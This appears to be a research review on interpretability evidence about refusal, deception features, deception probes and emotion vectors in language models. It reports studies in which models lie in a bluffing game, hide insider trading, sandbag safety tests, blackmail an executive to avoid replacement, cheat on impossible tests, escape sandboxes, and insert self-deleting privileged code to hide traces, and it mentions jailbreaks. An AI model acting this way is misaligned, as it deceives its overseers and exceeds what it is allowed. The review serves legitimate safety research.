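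Removing the markers reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 refused from 96% to 59%. The other two models still refused more than 80% without the markers, so the markers cannot be the only place where refusal begins.

The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the first point. They calculated a refusal direction the same way, using refused and accepted requests at the second point. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet steering with either could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the most effective layers of Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

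Both directions might still have promoted refusal by different routes. To check, the researchers added a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmless request was therefore "No", which resembles a refusal. Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

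The harmfulness direction produced refusals in one task and agreement in the other, so it can't just promote words of refusal. This is good evidence that the direction influences how these models classify a request, and that refusal partly depends on something else.

Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) seem to exploit this separation. They weakened the refusal signal, but the activations at the end of the request still resembled those for harmful requests. After training on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to comply, but the harmfulness signal barely changed.

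Zhao and colleagues call this signal the model's "belief", but they measured whether the activations were closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. The signal was not always reliable. In Qwen2, it identified 75% of the harmful requests that had succeeded through persuasion, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. For jailbreaks that used elaborate templates, it identified 54%, while Llama Guard 3 identified 91%.

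The two positions may not generalise to other models either. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often found "harmful request" features active on the line breaks after the request, where Zhao and colleagues would expect the model to represent mainly refusal. A model could represent harmfulness and refusal separately even at the same token.

The same ambiguity affects features labelled "deception". A feature that is active both on stories about lying and just before the assistant says something false could represent the topic of lying, a judgement that a statement is false, or a tendency to make false statements. Steering alone may not distinguish these possibilities if all three would change the reply in the same way. Researchers would need a task in which each possibility would lead to a different reply, as with the question about harm.

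### Brains and networks as objects of study

Experiments on language models avoid many of the practical problems that have held back research on mirror neurons:

| | Brains | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A small sample of cells, or signals averaged over many | Every unit, on every token |
| Intervening | Usually affects a whole area and may spread | Can change one feature at one token |
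| Repeating a trial | The person or animal has changed since the last one | The same calculation can run again with one change |
| The unit | A cell | A direction that depends on the method used to find it |

In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, which *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists as the first advantage of studying such networks. Interventions are also far cleaner than strokes or magnetic pulses, because researchers can ablate a feature in a language model, compare the result with an otherwise identical run, and then restore the model exactly.

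Their main difficulty is knowing what to intervene on. Lindsey and colleagues say that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy, whereas cells are well defined. The dictionaries are also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so they missed up to 35%, some of which could matter to the behaviour under study. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million working features.

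Even a feature with a good label can contribute something different in each context. One of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found was active on texts about law and government in Texas. In the Dallas prompt, it helped identify the state, and its connection with law was largely irrelevant. A label like "Texas law" would accurately describe the texts that activate the feature but miss what it did in that prompt.

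Ablating a feature can underestimate its role if another route leads to the same answer. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "basketball" partly through features specific to Jordan and partly through a general tendency to name a sport. Removing one route could leave the answer intact even if the model normally uses both.

Steering is more likely to overestimate, because it often sets features far outside their normal range. Even in the inhibition experiments on the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues set features to negative multiples of their original values, although a feature cannot go below zero by itself.

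A better test of shared function would use activation strengths that occur naturally in the model. Researchers could measure how active a feature is when the model reads about another person, then set it to that level while the assistant writes. They could also ablate the feature when it is naturally active, and check whether ablating it during reading makes the model misunderstand the text and whether ablating it during writing changes the model's behavior.

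## Features labelled deception

If a feature were active whenever a model was about to lie, developers could monitor that feature without having to catch the lie. Templeton and colleagues described this as a long-term hope when they published their features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They found most features of interest by giving the model prompts on a topic and checking which ones were active. For some topics, they had Claude models write the prompts, such as examples of "AIs pretending to be good".

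### Secrecy, biding time and treacherous turns

The features include one for secrecy, one for influence and manipulation, one for biding time and hiding strength, and one for treacherous turns. In writing about AI risk, a treacherous turn is when a system that behaved well while it was weak stops behaving well once it is strong enough.

The texts that most activated these features, however, were mostly about people. In the examples for biding time, a man stays silent for nearly ten years, and an army endures humiliation because it is too weak to fight. The treacherous-turn feature was active on text about a prosecutor who breaks his word after a confession and a company that introduces advertising once it dominates its market. The secrecy examples include black ops and a donation to a synagogue under another name. The researchers also trained their sparse autoencoders on text without dialogues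 in the format Claude uses with its users, so the labels describe what people do, not what the assistant does.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, the assistant, thinking out loud in a scratchpad, planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. A feature found through stories about secretive people therefore changed what the model wrote in its own voice. This is evidence of shared function, but it is hard to say how much, because strong steering tends to make a model write about the feature's topic. Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature set to its maximum kept mentioning the bridge, even when the subject was pizza. A plan to keep a secret is also text about secrecy, so steering could have produced it in the same way. To separate the two explanations, one would have to check whether the steered assistant also withholds information in conversations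 where secrecy never comes up.

The clamp also set the feature far outside its normal range. Templeton and colleagues made the model write racist text by clamping another feature even more strongly, but they cautioned that this did not mean the model would write such text in normal operation.

Features with quite different labels can also make the assistant say false things. A user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". By default, the assistant replied that the saying was old and well known. With a feature for sycophantic praise set to five times its maximum activation, it accepted the claim and called the user an unmatched genius. A monitor that tracked only features labelled deception might well have missed this false reply.

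Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features. They distinguish between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". A feature's activity on stories about betrayal is evidence that the model knows about lies. The clamped secrecy feature is evidence that the model is capable of lying, since the model can plan a lie when someone forces the feature up. Evidence that it actually lies would have to come from cases in which the assistant deceives someone without intervention.

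### A false answer and a feature for inner conflict

The researchers' closest case is one in which the assistant, without any steering, falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. They singled out the dilemma feature in that case, not one for secrecy or manipulation.

Strengthening the dilemma feature made the answer honest. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty had the same effect, which is much easier to predict from its label. If the dilemma feature had been driving the false answer, one would expect strengthening it to make the answer more firmly false. Perhaps more "conflict" leads to a confession, as it often does in stories about people with a guilty secret, but this is a guess.

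The researchers see an advantage in sparse autoencoders' ability to find a feature nobody would have thought to look for. That is fair, but it also means that a developer who had listed deception features in advance could have missed this one.

It is also unclear whether the false answer was a lie. Lying means saying something you believe to be false, usually to mislead. The model had access to the relevant fact, because under steering it explained that it could not really forget. But someone who is asked to "forget I said that" will often say "done" without meaning to deceive. The assistant's answer could be a false statement of fact or a polite formula, and the text doesn't show which.

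### Lies in a bluffing game

DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, avoided this ambiguity by using a game in which false answers are easy to identify. They gave a model the transcript of an invented political game with five players and told it that it was the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. After five rounds, the other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. The researchers counted any false claim about the model's team as deception.

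All 38 models tested lied at least once. Most did so nearly every time, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. In a variant with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted to being a Liar. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, so one that lied in both of two trials could have a true lying rate as low as about 16%.

The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google published. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the deceptive examples. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

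Some of the examples came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of inside information from its managers. Gemma was only reading those lies, and the labelled features were mostly inactive there too. This is evidence against the idea that the features respond to lies the model reads about but not to lies it tells.

A simpler explanation is that these features respond to talk about deception, such as a story in which a man betrayed his friend or a politician misled the public. A lie seldom contains words like "betrayed" or "misled", because they would expose it. A Fascist Leader who claims to be a Liberal uses the same sentence as an honest Liberal. A labeller who sees only the texts that activate a feature most could easily write "deception" for a feature that responds to accusations of deception.

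The one active feature, a secrecy feature, is hard to interpret because the game's instructions are full of secret loyalties and hidden roles, so it could well be active even if the model answered honestly. Its activity is evidence of lying only if the feature is less likely to be active when the model answers honestly in the same game. When models lie almost every time, there are few honest answers to use for this comparison.

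*The Secret Agenda* is also not entirely consistent about which features were active. The main text describes the features for betrayal and political falsehoods as dormant in most examples, while the appendix says that these two features and the secrecy one "are consistently flagged". This may only mean that they kept turning up in searches for words such as "deception" and "falsehood", but the passage does not make that clear.

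### Turning the features down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying. They used a steering tool from the company Goodfire, which lets a user set features in Llama 3.3 70B anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). They renamed the teams Snails and Slugs to avoid political associations. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", but the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. The tool did work on simpler topics. For example, suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

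The result is less absolute than the headline claim that steering failed to prevent lying. The appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features completely at the same time occasionally stopped the lie, but the text became badly incoherent.
- Maximising a feature for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising a feature for "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts where it otherwise did not.

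The last exception is the most interesting for the question of shared function. Judging by its label, the feature responds to texts about victims of deception, yet strengthening it could make the model deceive. In this it resembles the secrecy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The evidence is anecdotal, with no count of how often this happened, and the feature was again at its maximum.

The prompt may have hidden smaller effects. The model was told to play "ruthlessly to win" and, in the political version, that winning was its only concern. Suppose this makes the odds of lying 999 to 1. Suppressing a feature that divides those odds by ten would lower the rate of lying from 99.9% to about 99%, too small a change to notice in a few trials. If the model lied half the time, the same effect would lower the rate from 50% to about 9%. A prompt that put less pressure on the model to win would therefore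 make the test far more sensitive.

Other routes to the same answer could also preserve the lie when one feature is missing, as happened with Michael Jordan and basketball in the last section. A search by label groups features that should not all have the same effect on honesty. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists features labelled "secret" and "confidentiality and secrecy", but also several labelled "reveal" and one labelled "disclosure". Suppressing a feature for revealing things might well make a model less honest.

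The researchers offer two explanations. The features may affect how a lie is worded rather than whether the model lies, since steering sometimes changed the form of the lie. Or whatever produces the lie may be so closely tied to playing the game that removing it leaves the model unable to play. Suppressing or strengthening features related to identity often had this effect, and the model repeated fragments such as "I am is".

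They acknowledge that they had no money for computing and lost some of their records when a website closed. They also accept that testing a model told to win at all costs gives no evidence about whether models deceive spontaneously. The experiment is best read as good evidence against trusting these particular labels, but much weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders contain no features that matter for lying.

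### Did the unlabelled features detect deception?

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked at all the features together. They wrote 149 prompts, based on the earlier stock-trading experiment, designed to get Llama to trade on inside information. They sorted the answers into those in which Llama made the trade, those in which it found the trade but did not make it, and refusals. When they plotted the feature activations in two dimensions, the answers with trades and the refusals formed separate clusters.

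They describe this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but a response that openly trades on a tip breaks the rules and may still be honest. In the original experiment, the deception came afterwards, when the trader lied to its managers about why it had bought the shares.

The features that best distinguished the two groups support this reading. Their labels were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". An answer that orders shares contains a quantity and a transaction, while a refusal usually does not. These features could therefore separate the groups perfectly without representing anything about ethics or deception.

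The researchers also compared two models and found similar clusters in both. They take this as a sign that representations of ethical decisions may be robust across model sizes. But the answers apparently came from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and the 8-billion-parameter version seems only to have processed them as input. If so, the clusters appeared even in a model that had made no decision, which would suggest that they came from the text of the answers.

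It would be useful to check the pattern on a separate set of answers, because each dictionary had about 65,000 features and there were only 149 prompts. If none of the features were related to the type of answer, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 3,250. Picking the features with the largest differences will always produce a striking heatmap. Training a classifier on some prompts and testing it on others would show how much of the pattern is real. Testing it on trades that the model reported honestly or dishonestly would show whether any of the pattern concerns deception.

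### Probes trained on instructed lies

Probes avoid the problem of labels. Templeton and colleagues tried something similar on a very small scale. They subtracted the average activations for a few negative examples from those for a few positive ones, but in most cases the resulting direction did not steer the model as expected.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained probes on larger sets of examples in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). One set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of answers to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases of deception, in which Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeLeeuw and colleagues had steered, concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

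The standard measure for such a probe is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers.

Whether that is good enough depends on how common deception is. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of a million answers, the probe would catch at least 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones. It would also flag about 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones, so only around 9% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probes were promising but not yet a robust defence.

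False alarms may also be more frequent in conversations about deception, where they matter most. The ordinary chats used to set the threshold had nothing to do with deception, so they cannot show how often the probe would react when an assistant honestly explains how a fraud works or writes dialogue for a con man in a novel. If the probe picked up a representation that is active both when a model reads about deception and when it deceives, it would give false alarms in these cases.

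A probe trained on instructed lies could have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. The tests on concealed trading partly address this, because a probe that detected only such instructions should have done much worse there. But a probe that does well on several examples of deception may still fail on other kinds. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four models, varying both the reason for lying and the subject of the lie. The three detection methods tested systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially when a reader could not tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied, which is when developers would most want a detector that examines the model's internals.

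### Knowing which answers are lies

These results all depend on correctly labelled examples. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks enough examples that anyone can confidently call deceptive or honest. Chughtai had also worked on the Apollo probes, so the criticism does not come from someone hostile to the method. The three researchers consider several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

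Few examples of deception are both clear and natural, as the cases described so far illustrate. In the bluffing game, the answer is clearly false and the model has the true answer in its prompt. But the model has been told to win, and lying is a legitimate move in the game, so a detector that catches such lies may be detecting gameplay. In the request to forget a word, nobody told the model to deceive, but it is doubtful whether its false answer was a lie.

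A model's written reasoning can help identify deception. In the game, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that "since the system can't verify, you can lie", then settled on claiming to be a Liberal. This is good evidence that the false claim was not a slip, and it does not rely on any feature. But a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation that produced its answer. A model might deceive without ever writing "you can lie", and a detector that researchers had checked only against models that do write it might miss that deception.

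### The model's own lies and the lies it reads about

The most useful experiment for testing the inference from shared activation to shared function would directly compare a model's own lies with lies told by others. Nobody seems to have published that comparison with the rest of the text held constant. The bluffing game would suit it well, because the same model could either answer as the Fascist Leader or read the same transcript as a record of somebody else's game. Both versions would also need honest answers, for instance from a player who really is a Liberal.

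What a feature represents would then show in the pattern across four conditions:

| What the feature responds to | The model lies | The model is honest | It reads a lie | It reads an honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with hidden roles | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Any lie, whoever tells it | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| The model's own lies | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
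| Lies told by others | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

DeLeeuw and colleagues showed only that their secrecy feature was active when there was a lie, so it would fit any of the first three rows. A feature for accusations of deception would fit none of them and could be inactive in all four conditions, unless another player called someone a liar.

The timing of the measurement also matters. A model processes its own words as it writes, so a probe that averages over a whole answer mixes producing the lie with reading it. Measuring just before the answer begins, as Templeton and colleagues did in the "forget" case, avoids this problem, although the model's activations may not yet determine that it will lie.

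Even a feature that fitted the second row perfectly would have shown only shared activation. If it also had a shared function, ablating it should make the model lie less when playing and become worse at identifying which other players had lied.

### From a concealment feature to a claim about the model

Developers have begun to use such features to assess new models. In April 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey described an examination of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity before its limited release. He wrote that the model showed "notably sophisticated (and often unspoken) strategic thinking", sometimes in service of unwanted actions.

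TechRadar's *Quand une IA apprend à tricher sans le dire* recounts one of Lindsey's examples. The model had to change files that it had no permission to edit, so it inserted code that would run with higher privileges into a configuration file and made the code delete itself afterwards. The model's stated explanation was that this kept the record of file changes clean, which Lindsey called plausible. Anthropic's tools detected internal signals associated with concealment, and a system that translates the model's activity into words described the step as a cleanup to avoid detection.

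This account moves from an active feature, to a description of the feature in words, to a claim about why the model did something. The feature is evidence that the model meant to hide its traces. But writing about computer security often discusses code that deletes itself after an attack, usually for concealment, so a concealment feature could be active because the model was writing that kind of code, whatever the reason for it in this case. It would be more informative to suppress the feature and check whether the model still wrote the self-deleting step, or to give the model the same task with an assurance that nobody minded the traces.

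In another example, the model used macros despite an instruction not to, and added a variable that suggested it had not used any. The output itself is misleading, so the case for calling it deceptive hardly depends on features. Lindsey also stressed that the most worrying examples came from early versions of the model and that Anthropic had largely fixed these problems in the final version.

The summaries of Anthropic's later system cards, which report its tests of new models, are more reserved. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' actions in cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low. Neither summary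 bases this rating on an active deception feature.

Claude Mythos 5.2 made the question more pressing in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

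Anthropic names interpretability research as one of four sources of evidence, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the misalignment risk is still low, but he complained that such ratings come down to "vibes". Intervening on the model's features could make part of the judgement firmer. If researchers suppressed the features that represent the suspicion of being tested and the model then left the sandbox much more often, the 3.1% figure would be due in large part to the model recognising the test.

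## Emotion and persona features that fire on characters and steer the assistant

The labels on the deception features in the last section were poor guides to what the model did. Two other studies avoid this problem, and they provide the best evidence so far that what a model uses to represent characters in a text also affects how the assistant behaves. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic derived directions from stories about people with a known emotion, then measured how those directions affected the assistant. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI started from a change in the assistant's behaviour, searched for features that could produce it, and only then looked at which texts activated those features.

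### Emotion vectors from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each one. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.

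The researchers then ran the model on the stories, averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, and calculated a direction for each emotion, which they called an emotion vector:

"desperate" vector = average activation on "desperate" stories − average activation across all emotions

They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in neutral dialogues, since these presumably had nothing to do with emotion.

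The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number in the message changed. The vectors' activity during the assistant's reply correlated more strongly with their activity just before the reply (r = 0.87) than with their activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

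Similar emotions have similar vectors. The vectors differ most along an axis that runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions (valence), and next most along one that runs from low to high intensity (arousal). For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on these axes correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check and expect that much simpler models of word meaning would have the same structure. We can therefore infer from the geometry that Claude has learned how emotion concepts relate to one another, but we can infer little about what it does with them.

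The researchers first tested how the vectors affect the model's preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read the description of an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model chose half the time would win about 77% of its comparisons with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

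### The "desperate" vector in the blackmail test

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that an executive called Kyle will soon restrict its access and is having an affair. The "desperate" vector was barely active on the routine emails at the start. Its activity rose sharply when the model read Kyle's message begging another employee to keep the affair private. Its activity was high again when the assistant reasoned that it had seven minutes left and decided to threaten Kyle. It dropped when the assistant answered an ordinary email from the chief executive.

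So the same direction was active on both another person's desperation and the assistant's own reasoning. By itself this is weak evidence of shared function, because a passage about having seven minutes left is desperate text no matter who wrote it. The researchers also compared six versions of the prompt, with 50 replies to each. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activity before the assistant had written anything. But whatever made those prompts more desperate could have encouraged blackmail without acting through this direction.

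To test whether the vector itself made a difference, they steered the model in a related scenario, in which a new AI system is about to replace Alex and Kyle controls the transition. A strength of 0.05 means that the change is 5% as large as a typical activation in that layer:

| Change at strength 0.05 | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
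| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |

Adding "desperate" multiplied the odds of blackmail by about nine. The unsteered blackmail rate of 22% left more room for change than there was in the bluffing game, where lying was nearly constant.

The results for other emotions make it less likely that any strong negative emotion would have had the same effect. Adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding a little "angry" increased it, but at strength 0.1 the assistant told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over Kyle. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the assistant showed fewer moral reservations. We would expect roughly these differences between an angry character in a novel and an overconfident one.

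All the blackmail results come from an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version recognised the test so often that it never blackmailed anyone in this scenario. The experiment shows what the vector could do in a closely related model, but the percentages don't measure how often the released version would blackmail someone.

### Cheating on impossible tests

The researchers ran a similar experiment with seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they raised the steering strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Doing the same with "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

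One task was to add up lists of numbers, the longest with 100,000 entries, faster than Python's built-in function can. The numbers in each test list happened to be evenly spaced, so the assistant could cheat by checking a few entries and then using a formula that gives wrong answers on most other lists. It did this 30% of the time without steering, 100% of the time with "desperate" added at strength 0.05, and never with "desperate" subtracted.

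In the transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, the steered assistant cheated, though its reasoning was methodical and showed no visible emotion. If steering had only changed the topic, as with the Golden Gate Bridge, the reasoning should have sounded desperate. This is one example, and they give no count of similar transcripts, but even one is hard to explain as a change of topic. Subtracting "calm" had a more dramatic effect, with outbursts in capital letters.

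### Whose emotion is it?

Kyle and the assistant could share a vector because the model represents other people's emotions in the same way as the assistant's. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each of them an emotion at random. This let them calculate four sets of vectors:

| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
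|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker sets were very similar to each other, and so were the two other-speaker sets. But the present-speaker vector for an emotion was nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the other-speaker vector for the same emotion. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither kind of vector is specific to the assistant. The original vectors from the stories were closer to the present-speaker ones.

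If p is the present speaker's vector, o the other speaker's, and x the model's activation, steering with p at strength a leaves the reading along o unchanged when the two are exactly orthogonal:

(x + a·p) · o = x · o + a(p · o) = x · o

Later layers can still combine the two, but a probe for "the other speaker is desperate" would not detect the change at the layer where steering is applied.

This makes the result from the blackmail test less like mirroring than it first seems. The "desperate" vector seems to represent the emotion behind the current words, which are Kyle's when the model reads his email and the assistant's when it replies. If a desperate user received a calm answer, the model would represent the user's desperation during that answer mainly along another direction. A strict mirror mechanism would use one code for an emotion in oneself and in the other person. Claude's separate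 directions are closer to what researchers found in F5, where many cells respond to both performed and observed actions, but the population codes for the two are mostly different.

The two sets of vectors have the same internal structure, so fear is close to anxiety in both. The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain some information about how the present speaker might react, which would be useful for choosing a reply.

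The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, against about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has just had bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model might still retrieve an earlier emotion through attention when needed, or store a lasting one in a form that a linear probe would miss.

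Sofroniew and colleagues report "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour modelled on people experiencing an emotion and produced by representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim the model feels anything.

### The four claims, applied to "desperate"

The first section separated four claims about a shared unit. The evidence for the "desperate" vector differs a lot between them:

- The vector is active in both conditions. The blackmail transcript shows this directly, and so do the vectors' origins in stories about other people.
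- It carries the same information in both conditions. This holds if the comparison is between two people who are each speaking in turn. It fails if the comparison is between the assistant and the person it is answering, because the model then uses nearly orthogonal directions. Without a lasting state, the information is also about the current passage more than about a particular character.
- Acting depends on the vector. The steering results support this well, especially the fall from 22% to 0%. But subtracting a fixed amount can push a vector below any level it reaches naturally, so this is not quite the same as removing it.
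- Reading depends on the vector. Researchers have barely tested this. The preference experiment comes closest, since the steering there applied to words that the model was reading, but it measured what the model chose and not whether it misunderstood the description.

The results rule out toy network B, in which only recognising depends on the shared unit, but they do not distinguish A from C. One could distinguish them by subtracting "desperate" only while the model reads Kyle's email and then asking how Kyle feels. If the model still answered correctly, the vector would matter for what the assistant does but not for understanding Kyle. The blackmail experiment couldn't show this, because the researchers steered throughout the test.

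### Replications in open models

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can examine Claude's activations, so other researchers have turned to models with public weights. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the published method to Google's Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. Valence was again the main axis and correlated with human ratings at 0.72. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, almost exactly the original figure, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions. The median fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27 emotions, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

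This version of Gemma had been pretrained but not trained to act as an assistant. The structure of the emotion vectors therefore does not depend on assistant training, which fits the idea that the assistant draws on the model's machinery for characters. Part of the structure was present before Gemma's first layer, in the fixed vectors for individual tokens, where valence correlated with human ratings at 0.48.

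Hollowell did no steering, so the replication covers the geometry but not the more important results about behaviour. Agreement between studies of this kind can also be fragile. Hollowell cites work by Jeong in which differences in implementation nearly eliminated the agreement.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering a model's activations along an arousal direction raised or lowered its refusal rate on three benchmarks. Random directions had no systematic effect, so disturbing the activations is not enough to produce the result.

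The closest follow-up to the cheating experiment is *Breaking Bad* (2026), by Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues. They suspected that cheating depends on how badly a task is going. They had three open models write stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly. The stories could not use emotional words, mention cheating or state outright how the task was going. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for stories where the task went well from the average for stories where it went badly to get a "task badness" direction.

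In Qwen3.6-27B, this direction became more active over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible programming task, and less active afterwards. On one such task, the model cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting the task badness direction at strength 0.25 reduced this to 39%, a larger drop than from subtracting a desperation vector. On another task, adding the task badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

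Claude's "desperate" vector might therefore work partly by overlapping with a representation of failure, which would make "desperate" a slightly misleading label. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their direction into parts, the part related to mood reduced cheating the most. Mood and failure are hard to separate in stories because characters whose plans keep failing are usually unhappy.

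The experiment also provides some of the missing evidence about reading. With a moderate amount of the direction subtracted, Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other but kept trying honest solutions. At strength 0.5 it stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even straight after a message that they had failed. So the direction can affect both what the model does and how it reads a result. But that strength had also begun to impair the model's general abilities, which could explain some of the misreading.

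Caution is also warranted because the natural rise in task badness before cheating was only about a tenth as large as a steering strength of 0.25. If "desperate" moves on a similar scale in Claude, the 0.05 used in the blackmail test would be about twice the natural rise, still high but much closer to normal operation. The result also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high whether a failing model cheated or gave up honestly. Even in Qwen, in 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

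### Are these emotions or concepts of emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross (2026) accept that the vectors influence Claude's output but object to the name "functional emotions". They argue that in people, an emotion temporarily changes how the whole system works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They see no such change in Claude and prefer to call the vectors semantic representations of emotion concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly interprets the evidence as being about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

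This is a fair objection to the name, and the absence of a lasting state supports it. But Goldenberg and Gross go too far when they say there is no narrowing of attention. A transformer computes where to attend from its activations, so adding a vector could change which earlier tokens influence the reply. Researchers could measure whether the "afraid" vector makes Claude attend more to threats.

They also argue that a consistent vector for each emotion fits badly with evidence that the same human emotion produces varying brain activity. But the method itself creates much of this consistency, because averaging over 1,200 stories gives a single vector no matter how much the stories differ. Measuring how closely each story's activation matches the average would be more informative.

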